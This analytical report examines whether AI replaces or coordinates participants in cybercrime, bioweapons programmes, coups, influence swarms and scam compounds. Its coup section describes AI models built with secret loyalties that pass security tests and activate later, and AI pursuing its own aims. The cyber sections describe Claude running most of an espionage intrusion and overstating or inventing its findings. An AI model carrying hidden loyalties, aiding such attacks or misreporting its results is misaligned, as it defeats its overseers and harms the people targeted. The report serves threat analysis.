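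AI might let one organiser manage many more recruits. In an invented example, an organiser who works 40 hours a week and spends four of them exchanging messages with each recruit can manage ten recruits. If a model took over three of those four hours, the organiser could manage 40. Messaging recruits suits a model better than most other brokerage tasks because the messages are repetitive, the recruits may speak several languages, and an organiser who regards recruits as disposable can tolerate a model that sometimes misjudges them.

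But the limit rises to 40 only if time spent on messages is what sets it. Recruits also need equipment, transport and somewhere to stay, and 40 need four times as much as ten. More recruits also increase the organiser's risk of exposure. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of leading the police to the organiser, the total risk is about 10 percent with ten recruits and 33 percent with 40. Organisers reduce this risk by telling recruits very little and using intermediaries, though the intermediaries then know more than the recruits do.

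No one in this reporting describes a model that manages recruits. Catherine De Bolle, who led Europol until May 2026, told ABC News that AI, other new technology and the number of young people on digital platforms had made things "heaven for criminal networks". This is an informed opinion about a trend, and it does not separate AI's effect from social media's. In the cases Europol describes, the recruiters are people. For example, police in western Sweden arrested two 18-year-old men on suspicion of recruiting youngsters for killings in Sweden and Denmark.

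The closest documented practice is in online fraud. Europol reports that fraud networks increasingly use voice chatbots to screen large numbers of potential victims, so that human operators talk only to the promising ones. The networks also use AI to write the operators' scripts. Criminals therefore already have software that talks to many strangers at once, and some of the persuasion that works on victims would also work on recruits.

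Screening fraud victims and managing recruits still differ in what counts as success. A fraud succeeds if a few people out of thousands send money, and it hardly matters which ones. An organiser usually needs a particular person to be in a particular place at an agreed time, and has to judge from messages whether that person is frightened, lying or already talking to the police. Skill at screening victims doesn't show that a model can do this. The difference is smaller for simple tasks that many people could do equally well, such as opening bank accounts to move stolen money, so evidence from fraud is a better guide to whether AI could manage recruits for those tasks.

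Criminals can also manage large numbers of people without AI. One investment fraud ran call centres in Albania with around 450 employees, who worked in dedicated teams under team leaders and higher managers. It caused losses of at least €50 million before police dismantled it in 2026. A small network with no team leaders would have more to gain from AI than this one, because it could grow without first finding and paying trusted people to supervise the rest.

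## Replacing people instead of coordinating them

An organiser who uses AI to manage 40 recruits still depends on 40 people, any of whom might go to the police. If AI did the recruits' work, the organiser would not need them. This substitution supports a rival thesis that AI matters more for making groups unnecessary than for helping them work together.

### What a smaller group gains

Under the illustrative figures used earlier, shrinking a plot from ten members to three cuts its chance of exposure from about 40 percent to about 14 percent. Someone who works alone also avoids the expense of keeping employees quiet, which Reuter's bookmakers had.

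A smaller group has fewer people to pay, so crimes that bring in less money can become worth committing. In a hypothetical example, four criminals each want at least $20,000 to take part in a job, so it has to bring in $80,000. If one of them can do it alone with $500 worth of AI use, it has to bring in only $20,500, and targets worth between $20,500 and $80,000 become attractive. Someone working alone might want more than $20,000 for carrying all the risk, but the threshold would still fall unless they wanted at least $79,500.

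Google DeepMind's strategy paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that as software becomes able to carry out more actions in the real world, "a bad actor becomes less dependent on assistance from other humans". According to the paper, societies normally prevent serious harm by stopping some attacks before they happen and deterring people from attempting others. AI could weaken both defences by giving one user weapons expertise and a large workforce. It might also help that user avoid surveillance, though the paper leaves open whether AI would help offenders or the authorities more in this area. The paper does not measure how far any of this has gone.

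### Cybercrime as a test

If AI models replace people in malicious groups, this should show up early in cybercrime. Nearly all the work takes place on computers, gangs have traditionally divided it among specialists, and AI companies can see part of what their users do. Most of Conti's staff, for example, wrote and tested software, which current models do well. For the same reasons, success at replacing people in cybercrime is weak evidence that models could replace them in crimes that need drivers, couriers or fighters.

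Most of the documented cases come from reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In August 2025 it said that a single criminal had used Claude to do the work of a team, stealing data from at least 17 organisations and demanding payment. A person still directed that operation closely.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group's software split each intrusion into jobs for separate copies of Claude. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

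People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operators spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. At ten minutes for every four hours, one person could in principle supervise 24 such intrusions at once.

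The number would be lower in practice because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. But an operator can test a password without asking anyone, whereas Shapiro's terrorist leaders had to ask their middlemen for receipts.

Anthropic did not estimate how many fewer people the group needed, and the share of the work that AI does not translate directly into a number of people. If AI does 80 percent of the work, a fifth of the staff can do as much as before, or the same staff can do five times as much. A state-backed group with plenty of trained people may well prefer to do more. This group apparently handed its access to some networks to other teams. Besides replacing people, Claude helped them coordinate, because it kept detailed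 records that made it easier for one operator to take over from another.

### Doubts about the 2025 report

Many specialists were unconvinced. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that security researchers and AI practitioners accused Anthropic of overstating the incident, and that some called its report "made up". One complaint was that the report lacked indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as the tools involved or the computers it came from. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that investigators usually publish these so that other victims can recognise the same attacker. A security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop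 that he could not disclose everything that pointed to China.

Without that evidence, outsiders could not check who was responsible or how much of the work AI had done. Anthropic inferred the 80 to 90 percent figure from the number, speed and pattern of requests. At its peak the campaign made several requests per second, too fast for a person to have typed each one. But the share of actions a machine performs can differ greatly from how much it contributes to the result. A person might spend ten minutes choosing the right target and contribute more than thousands of automated checks.

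The criticism therefore casts more doubt on the percentage than on the finding that AI carried out long stretches of real intrusions. Anthropic has since addressed part of the complaint by including indicators of compromise for several newer cases in its September 2026 report.

### Skill and danger in 832 accounts

Single cases cannot show whether AI generally makes less skilled people dangerous. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, so the sample was not random.

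Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score measures how much concern a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack would succeed, so a user rated medium risk or higher did not necessarily do serious damage.

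The finding about skill bears more directly on substitution. Users' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score (r = 0.28), so skill accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in it (0.28² ≈ 0.08). This could be because the model supplied skills that users lacked, or because the most skilled attackers avoided Claude or escaped detection. In the second case, the sample would be missing the people most likely to show a link between skill and risk.

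Few of these users had handed whole operations over to AI. Of the 832 accounts, 69 percent used Claude to develop tools, mostly malicious software, but only 54 (6.5 percent) used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. A team can share one account and one person can open several, so the study cannot show whether groups had become smaller.

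### One person with 42 targets

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a clearer case of one person doing a team's work. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist, someone who breaks into computers for a political cause, used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. At least 14 of the 42 organisations on the hacktivist's list suffered a break-in. The hacktivist then combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows of leaked data and published a service for searching by name for people connected with a political movement.

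Anthropic judges that a campaign like this would have needed many skilled operators as recently as a year earlier. That is plausible, but nobody observed a comparable hacktivist attempt one without AI. Anthropic also chose the most notable cases it had found, so they show what one person can do with AI, not what people who misuse it typically do.

The hacktivist also relied on other people's work. The campaign used attack software that others had published, and it ran for a month on stolen access to AI models. Other criminals sell such access through brokers. Someone who downloads a tool or buys access benefits from other people's work without agreeing a plan with them, much like a customer on a dark-web market. Software and markets may therefore account for part of what looks like AI replacing a team.

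The same report also covers organised groups. A Russian-speaking espionage operation used AI at every stage of attacks on more than 20 organisations, with people stepping in mainly to adjust the automated routines. In China, several operators, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations, running separate lines of work in parallel and sharing tools. Across all its cyber cases, Anthropic found that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, including whom to attack and how to make money from the results. Greater AI autonomy did not always mean greater harm, since some of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

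### The simulated company network

All these cases involve models older than the best ones available in December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured how far newer models can get without human help in attacking cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on one of its ranges, which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours.

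AISI then spent five months building a much harder range called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of it in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
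|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. A criminal would once have had to find and pay specialists for this kind of work, and the $168 it cost is less than most specialists charge for a day. The results also make it more plausible that AI can carry out most of an intrusion, although they can't confirm that it did so in the 2025 campaign.

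The test conditions favoured the models in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, sets out:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI responded to the attack.
- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.
- One of the usual Windows security features was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
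- The network was small, had no real users and did not use the cloud services on which most organisations rely.
- The goal was narrow: to gain administrative control of one part of the network.

A security team that noticed the intruder during those 15 hours might have stopped it. OpenAI's ordinary customers also get the models with the safeguards on. But AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

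A second outside test suggests that experts are still needed for the hardest work. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested whether the model could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17 percent, but neither solved any in the top category. A criminal who needed a result at that level would still have to buy it or find a person who could produce it.

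### What AI cannot replace

Google DeepMind's paper concerns an AI at least as good as 99 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Such a system could plan a smuggling run, but somebody would still have to drive. ISWAP's members learned from a model how to jump trenches on motorcycles, but fighters still had to ride them. Replacing a plot's planners and programmers with AI also does little to keep it secret if the police were always most likely to catch the drivers.

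Other plans need someone in a particular position, such as an employee who can approve a payment or open a secure building. A model may be able to describe exactly what that employee should do and still be unable to do it. Cybercriminals can often solve this problem by stealing a password, which is how most break-ins began in one set of cases that Anthropic investigated. But one Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. A general's authority over soldiers would be harder to steal than a password, which affects whether a few people could seize power without many supporters.

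An audience is hard to replace too. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Writing them by hand would have taken a large staff, but hardly anyone seems to have read them. In Anthropic's report, the influence operations that reached the most real people did so through state media, which already had an audience.

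Established groups may also gain as much from AI as individuals do, but this would not refute the substitution thesis. Suppose AI makes everyone ten times as capable, so that one person goes from 1 unit of capability to 10 and a group of ten goes from 10 to 100. The group is still ten times as capable as the individual, but the individual can now cause a harm that takes 8 units, which only the group could cause before. Coordination still matters for a harm that takes 50 units, which the group can now cause but the individual cannot.

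Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that AI has evened out attackers' abilities and that state-sponsored attackers now differ from others more in intent than in sophistication. Its cases aren't enough to tell whether this is true. The hacktivist got into a third of the organisations on the list, while the Chinese group of 2025 got into only a handful of about 30. But political parties and think tanks are probably easier to break into than large technology companies and government agencies, and the Chinese group was using an earlier generation of models.

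### When help with coordination still matters

Once AI can do the work of every accomplice and one person can do the rest, that person no longer needs help with coordination to cause the harm. Some data theft and extortion has probably reached this point. Preventing models from helping groups organise would not affect such crimes, because they no longer involve a group.

In many plans, AI will replace only some of the participants. Of the three groups in three countries, it might replace the one with technical training, but the plan would still need the group with the money and the group with the route across the border. They would have one relationship to establish instead of three. That is much less coordination, but the two groups still have to find each other and decide whether to trust each other, and replacing the third does not make this any easier.

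Suppose a plan needs four outside partners, and the planner has an independent 60 percent chance of securing each one. The chance of securing all four is 0.6^4, or about 13 percent.

| | Four partners needed | Two partners needed |
|---|---|---|
| No help with coordination (60% each) | 13% | 36% |
| Some help with coordination (70% each) | 24% | 49% |

If AI can reliably do the work of two of a plan's four partners, the plan's chance of success rises from 13 to 36 percent. If AI instead helps the planner deal with people, and raises each partner's chance of doing their part from 60 to 70 percent, the plan's chance rises to 24 percent. Doing both raises it to 49 percent. But substitution reduces the proportional benefit of better coordination, which nearly doubles the plan's chance when it needs four partners but raises it by only about a third when it needs two. If AI replaces every partner,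 better coordination has no benefit.

The calculation assumes that the planner keeps the same plan, but groups may instead use the labour they save to attempt something larger, which can create new coordination work. One Russian-run propaganda operation in the Central African Republic used Claude to replace some of its writers and supervise the rest. Claude wrote radio scripts, drafted employment contracts, scored staff articles and recommended whom to dismiss. In other influence operations, the organisers put instructions, approved sources and banned words into shared files that the AI followed. Anthropic found that the people producing the content "never needed to coordinate with or even know one another". Those operations still had several members, but the files replaced much of the communication they would otherwise have needed.

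## Which harms depend on many participants

AI can make some of a propagandist's writers unnecessary, but it cannot yet do the same for a smuggler's drivers or a general's soldiers. How much the worry about coordination matters therefore depends on the harm. Three questions help to sort the cases:

- Does the harm need several willing parties?
- Is coordinating them the bottleneck?
- Can AI supply the link between them, or do the work of the people who are missing?

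Some harms are easy to exclude because they do not depend on many participants. Much data theft, for example, now needs only one person. The five harms below are harder to classify because each has at some time needed a large organisation.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo, ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme of any non-state group. According to Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral work on viruses. Yet its biological attacks appear to have harmed nobody. Its chemical weapons killed and injured people on several occasions, but fell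 far short of causing the apocalypse that its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to hasten.

Aum had enough willing people and, with a loyal core and a single leader, did not need a broker. About a dozen members of Asahara's inner circle personally carried out the attacks and assassinations, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what they were for. The inner circle's earlier crimes, which included killing a member who wanted to leave, made it hard for anyone else to back out. Gambetta describes this kind of mutual hold among criminals.

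Aum Shinrikyo had trouble organising its weapons work. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) blames unchecked fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leadership. Several members travelled to an archive in Serbia to research earthquake machines. A language model could have told them that this was a waste of time, but so could many physicists, and the advice would have helped only if Asahara had listened. Secrecy also disrupted the work. When police arrested three of the sect's leaders over a land purchase in 1990, Aum expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It did not revive the biological programme until 1992.

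Bleek thinks Aum faced so many obstacles that removing one would not have been enough. In a hypothetical programme with four necessary and independent stages, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is 0.01 percent. Making one stage certain raises this to only 0.1 percent. A group in that position would still be very likely to fail, even with perfect coordination.

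Aum was a single, strange group, so it is a poor basis for generalising. The best-known wider comparison is Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an article she expanded into a book in 2014. The book covers the American and Soviet state programmes and the smaller, covert ones of Iraq, South Africa and Aum. Its central concept is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words.

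Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from physics in Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality so good that Western colleagues suspected them of making up the results. After the Soviet Union collapsed, one of these scientists visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method. Even then, the British team needed about a year of practice to match the results.

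Weapons scientists had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Leading Soviet virologists at a new institute needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced colleagues. American veterans told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that they had needed about two decades. Some of the knowledge was spread across whole teams, so no single member could take it elsewhere. In one Soviet case, staff at a production plant received extensive instructions but could not reproduce a weapon until some of its original developers came to help, and the work took five years.

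Passing on know-how is one of the eight tasks of coordination, so on this account coordination is part of the bottleneck. Secrecy makes this harder, because covert programmes keep their specialists apart, and a person with a problem may not know that a colleague has solved it. These programmes also choose people for loyalty. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and at one point a dentist ran one of South Africa's facilities. A model could carry written information between specialists who never meet, but the Soviet plant already had written information. It lacked what the developers had left out, mostly unknowingly.

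*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) praises the research in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, but one of the reviewers, Jacques Hymans, objects that the book never defines success. An army wants a weapon that works predictably and spares its own troops, while a group that only wants to kill may be satisfied with much less. The state programmes' long delays may therefore make the barrier for terrorists look higher than it is. Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was as badly organised as the book claims.

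Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that trusting the need for tacit knowledge to stop would-be weapon makers creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and they think language models can put into words much of what such a project needs. His case is a good counterexample to the idea that practical skill always requires a teacher, but it is weaker evidence about biology because living organisms behave less predictably than chemicals.

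Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that AI would change much, but she gave that opinion well before the models of 2026 existed. She argued that how dangerous a tool is depends on who uses it. Libya bought uranium enrichment equipment on the black market, and inspectors later found it still in its crates because nobody there knew how to use it. Unlike a centrifuge, a model can give instructions for its own use, and laboratory trials can test how far those instructions get a novice. If Brent and McKelvey are right, the main danger is that AI replaces the missing specialists, and its ability to bring separate groups together would matter little for this harm.

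### Simultaneous conventional attacks

Aum spent years and tens of millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons. Stratfor, a firm that analyses security risks, concludes that guns and explosives remain far cheaper and more effective for causing mass casualties. A group that wants to do more damage than one ordinary attack can may therefore try several at once, which usually requires willing people at every site.

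Attackers gain an advantage by striking at the same time, because the authorities raise their guard everywhere after the first attack. They can easily agree on a time without a language model. On 11 September 2001, nineteen men hijacked four aircraft in little more than an hour. Preparing several teams without detection is harder, because one arrest can reveal the whole plan, and a model that drew up a better timetable would not reduce that risk.

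An attack at several sites can also partly succeed, unlike a plan that needs every team. If each of four teams has an independent 70 percent chance of going through with its part, the chance that all four do so is only 24 percent, but the chance that at least one does is more than 99 percent. Poor coordination makes a multi-site attack less deadly without necessarily defeating it, so better coordination would increase the harm by less than it would in a plan that needs every team.

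Remote direction, unlike a timetable, lets an organiser change the plan after an attack has started. During the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, handlers in Pakistan followed the news on television and gave the gunmen instructions by phone. Indian authorities intercepted the calls, which later helped show who had organised the attack. A model could do some of a handler's work, such as translating or summarising news reports. But the handlers also had to urge the gunmen on when they hesitated, and nobody has published evidence on whether men in that position would obey a model.

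There is also little sign that handlers are in short supply, and the lower success rate of al-Qaeda plots tied to its senior leaders suggests that directing plots from a distance has drawbacks. People who are willing to attack, and can do so without losing their nerve or attracting attention, are probably scarcer, though no study has measured how many plots fail for lack of them.

Replacing people with machines could reduce the number of participants needed more than better communication could. Armed drones can take the place of attackers who would need courage and loyalty, and one person may be able to operate several. Boko Haram's drone attacks still needed people to acquire, maintain and launch the aircraft. If software did more of the flying, such attacks would depend less on the number of willing attackers and more on access to equipment.

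### Seizing power

Coups are the clearest case of a harm in which coordination decides the outcome. For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of all attempts fail. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose, whereas the usual explanations are that the stronger or more popular side wins.

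Most officers learn of a coup only after it has begun and must quickly pick a side. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that they find it hard to tell whether the coup will succeed, and that choosing the losing side is extremely dangerous. Suppose an officer gains 1 unit by ending up on the winning side, loses 10 by joining a coup that fails, and loses 4 by resisting one that succeeds. If p is the probability that the coup succeeds, the expected value is p − 10(1 − p) for joining and (1 − p) − 4p for staying loyal. Joining is better when p is above 11/16, or about 69 percent.

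If the officer sympathizes with the plotters, so that joining is worth 1 unit more whether or not the coup succeeds, the threshold falls only to 63 percent. With these invented numbers, the officer's opinion of the coup matters much less than the officer's guess about who will win. Every other officer is making the same guess, so there are two stable outcomes. Either everyone expects the coup to succeed and joins, which makes it succeed, or everyone expects it to fail and nobody joins, which makes it fail.

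Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. Singh calls this "making a fact", and a review in Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected. Private messages work poorly for this because an officer who receives one doesn't know who else did. A public broadcast works better because everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. This shared awareness is called common knowledge. Singh took much of the idea from Michael Chwe's work on it, according to Good Authority, a political science website.

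High rank helps coup plotters because senior officers can call meetings and give orders that people expect others to obey. Singh found that the plotters' rank was strongly correlated with success, but rank does not determine the outcome. In Turkey, junior officers succeeded in 1960, whereas attempts outside the chain of command failed in 1962, 1963 and 2016. During the 2016 attempt, the president urged people to resist in a video call shown on live television, which showed the whole country at once that the plotters had not captured him.

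AI could help coup plotters make their success look inevitable. A fabricated video of several generals declaring their support might only have to convince people for a few hours. But the government can fabricate videos too, and officers who know this will be slower to believe anything they see. A video call like the one President Erdoğan made during the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey would be less persuasive today, and so would a plotter's broadcast. Officers who cannot tell what is real may wait, which probably favours whichever side they already expected to win. It is therefore uncertain whether forgery makes coups more likely to succeed.

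Before a coup begins, a few plotters have to recruit others in secret, and anyone they approach may report them. A model can't verify a colonel's loyalty any better than a smuggler's. Coordination is the bottleneck for coups, but the most important parts of it are trust beforehand and shared expectations during the coup, and models have no proven advantage in either.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about substitution. Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, also discussed it in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the state running. They can refuse, and the fear that they will refuse deters leaders from trying. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this check,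 so that a very small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy. It describes three ways in which this might happen:

- A head of state or military leader replaces people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- The head of an AI project builds in a secret loyalty, which passes security tests and shows itself only after the armed forces have adopted the system.
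- A few people get exclusive access to systems far better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons development, and use them to gain power until they can take over.

Under Singh's theory, the coup would no longer be a coordination game. Soldiers watch each other and wonder who will move first, but copies of one AI system are likely to respond to an order in much the same way, and none of them has to worry about ending up on the losing side.

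An obvious objection is that the argument assumes states will put AI in control of large armed forces, which is the claim it most needs to show. Soldiers still do most of the fighting and guarding, and no government could replace them quickly or secretly. Legislators, officers and courts would have years to insist that no single person controls the systems. A defender of the paper could reply that armies under pressure from rivals may automate faster than they add safeguards, which is plausible but is a prediction about politics more than about AI.

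Building a secret loyalty into an AI model also takes accomplices, at least for now. Somebody has to design it, put it into the system and keep testers from finding it. If ten engineers had to know, all ten would have to stay quiet. As AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people need to know, which is a reason to monitor how few people can alter a powerful model without a colleague's approval.

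A would-be dictator would also have to trust the AI. Human supporters could check whether it was following orders, but the point of using AI is to do without them. A leader who replaces the army with AI may find that it has aims of its own. That risk should deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead anyway and hand power to a system that nobody controls.

The systems might also refuse illegal orders. If developers train them to do so, and others can verify that training, no copy will take part. Because the copies are so similar, obedience is more dangerous and refusal more reliable than in a human army. The outcome therefore depends largely on who decides what the systems will obey.

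Even if full automation is far off, as some critics think, partial automation could help a coup succeed. Suppose an army has ten brigades and a coup needs six. If each brigade has an independent 40 percent chance of joining, the plotters have about a 17 percent chance of getting at least six. If three of the ten are automated and obey the plotters, they need only three of the other seven, and their chance rises to about 58 percent. Real brigades do not decide independently, and Singh's theory suggests that the effect could be larger, because officers in the other seven would know about the three. Plotters could then use a modest number of obedient machines to persuade people that the outcome was already settled.

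These arguments are untested, since nobody has attempted such a coup. Singh's evidence on ordinary coups is much stronger, but it ends in 2000 and concerns only human armies. It supports the claim that human cooperation is an important check on seizures of power, but it can't show when AI might remove that check.

### Influence operations

Plotters bluff officers into thinking that everyone else has changed sides, and propagandists can do something similar to the public. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how groups of AI-controlled accounts might do this. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that:

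- keep persistent identities and memories;
- pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond;
- need little human oversight;
- can work across several platforms.

Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them easy to recognise. The accounts in an AI swarm could each have a different personality and join different communities. Schroeder and colleagues think a single adversary could operate thousands of these accounts.

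The aim would be to create a false consensus. People often treat agreement among strangers as evidence, which is reasonable if the strangers formed their opinions independently. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each independent endorsement doubles the odds in its favour. After five endorsements the odds are 32 to 1, or about 97 percent. If all five come from one operator, they are worth at most one endorsement, so a reader who doesn't know this will be about 97 percent confident when the probability should be no more than 67 percent.

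A swarm is a case of substitution rather than multi-party coordination, because one operator sets the goals for all the accounts. The operator gets the appearance of a crowd without recruiting one. The agents still have to fit their work together, which agents have done poorly on demanding team tasks. But creating a false consensus doesn't require precise teamwork, and some variety among the accounts makes it more convincing.

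Several real parties may still be behind the accounts. A government might commission a campaign from a private firm, which pays influencers and places stories with friendly news outlets. These parties have to agree on terms and keep quiet. AI may reduce their number, but it may not eliminate the need for them, especially where the campaign depends on someone who already has an audience.

A lack of coordination probably wasn't what limited the best-known past influence operation. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency paid a large staff to run Twitter accounts. Schroeder and colleagues cite research showing that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or voter turnout. They take this as an example of the limits of human-run operations, which are expensive and slow to adapt. It could equally show that it is hard to reach people who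 don't already agree and to change their minds. More accounts would help only if they were also better at getting into new communities.

Schroeder and colleagues note that language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings, which is some evidence that AI swarms could be persuasive. However, participants in an experiment have agreed to read what the model writes, unlike people scrolling past a stranger's post. Most of the paper is about what swarms could do, and Schroeder and colleagues call their predicted harms to democracy "conditional claims". They also mention trends that may limit the damage, such as growing scepticism about unverified content and people moving to smaller communities.

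A swarm might matter most where it gets real people to act together. Someone deciding whether to join a protest or a riot wants to know how many others will come, much as an officer wants to know how many others have joined a coup. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that agents on the edges of a social network, where mobilisation often begins, could tip people into action. The operator would then be coordinating people who had never met and did not know who had brought them together. This would be a new form of brokerage that gets round the problem of trust, because the participants would be trusting a crowd that the agents had faked. However, they would still find out how many people had really come when they arrived.

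Thousands of apparently unconnected accounts could harass one journalist or election official until that person withdrew from public life, without any crowd in the street. This once took many angry people or a large paid staff. Because there is a single target, the attacker doesn't need to reach a wide audience. Of the uses that Schroeder and colleagues describe, harassment seems the most likely to succeed with AI in place of human participants.

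### Industrial fraud

The scam compounds of South East Asia, unlike a swarm, use many real people to pose as somebody else. Workers befriend strangers online, often over weeks, and then persuade them to put money into fraudulent investments. The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) reports that the centres in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos employ as many as 300,000 workers. Traffickers attract many of them with fake advertisements for well-paid jobs, and the centres then use threats and abuse to force them to work.

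It is hard to tell how fast this workforce has grown. According to Fortune (2025), the UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and another 100,000 in Cambodia might be working under coercion. The 2026 figure includes Laos and apparently counts all workers, some of whom came willingly, so the difference between the two totals doesn't measure growth. But the UN's migration agency does report a sharp rise in the number of people trafficked.

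This fraud needs willing managers and outside specialists, but the people who send the messages need not be willing. The compounds take their passports and punish them for missing targets, which requires guards, walls and informers. A UN official quoted by NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, compared the business model to corporate franchising, with separate services for laundering money, trafficking people, smuggling migrants and harvesting data.

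These parties already coordinate well enough to steal on a vast scale. The same UN report put 2025 scam losses across East Asia, South East Asia, Australia and New Zealand at between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) lists networked groups, technology, money, political protection, people and geopolitics among the things that have helped scam centres grow. A model can't replace the corrupt officials who provide political protection. Industrial fraud requires coordination, but little suggests that a lack of it limits the industry now.

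The compounds do use AI to organise their work. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used. One uses language models to help translate more than 100 languages. The other manages conversations on 15 platforms, drafts automatic replies, and lets scammers pass victims to one another. Passing on victims is coordination in the strict sense, but ordinary sales software has long let staff do the same with customers. The translation and the replies depend more on AI, but they mainly make each worker more productive.

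AI can also do some of the work by itself. The Pioneer's *Amrita university finds AI is accelerating online scams, trafficking networks* (2026) describes a week-long experiment in which participants chatted with an AI agent and a trained human operator, believing both were people. They went along with the AI agent's requests 46 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the human operator. People may agree to a request in an experiment more readily than they would hand over their savings. But in this experiment the AI agent was better than the human operator at building trust, which is most of what the forced workers do over days or weeks.

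Some humanitarian experts therefore expect AI to replace the workers. Ling Li, who co-wrote a book on the compounds, told Fortune (2025) that AI already wrote and sent the first messages to victims in some centres and might eventually take over the later steps. But the use of AI had not reduced trafficking by early 2026, according to The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026), and in July of that year the UN migration agency reported that trafficking had risen sharply.

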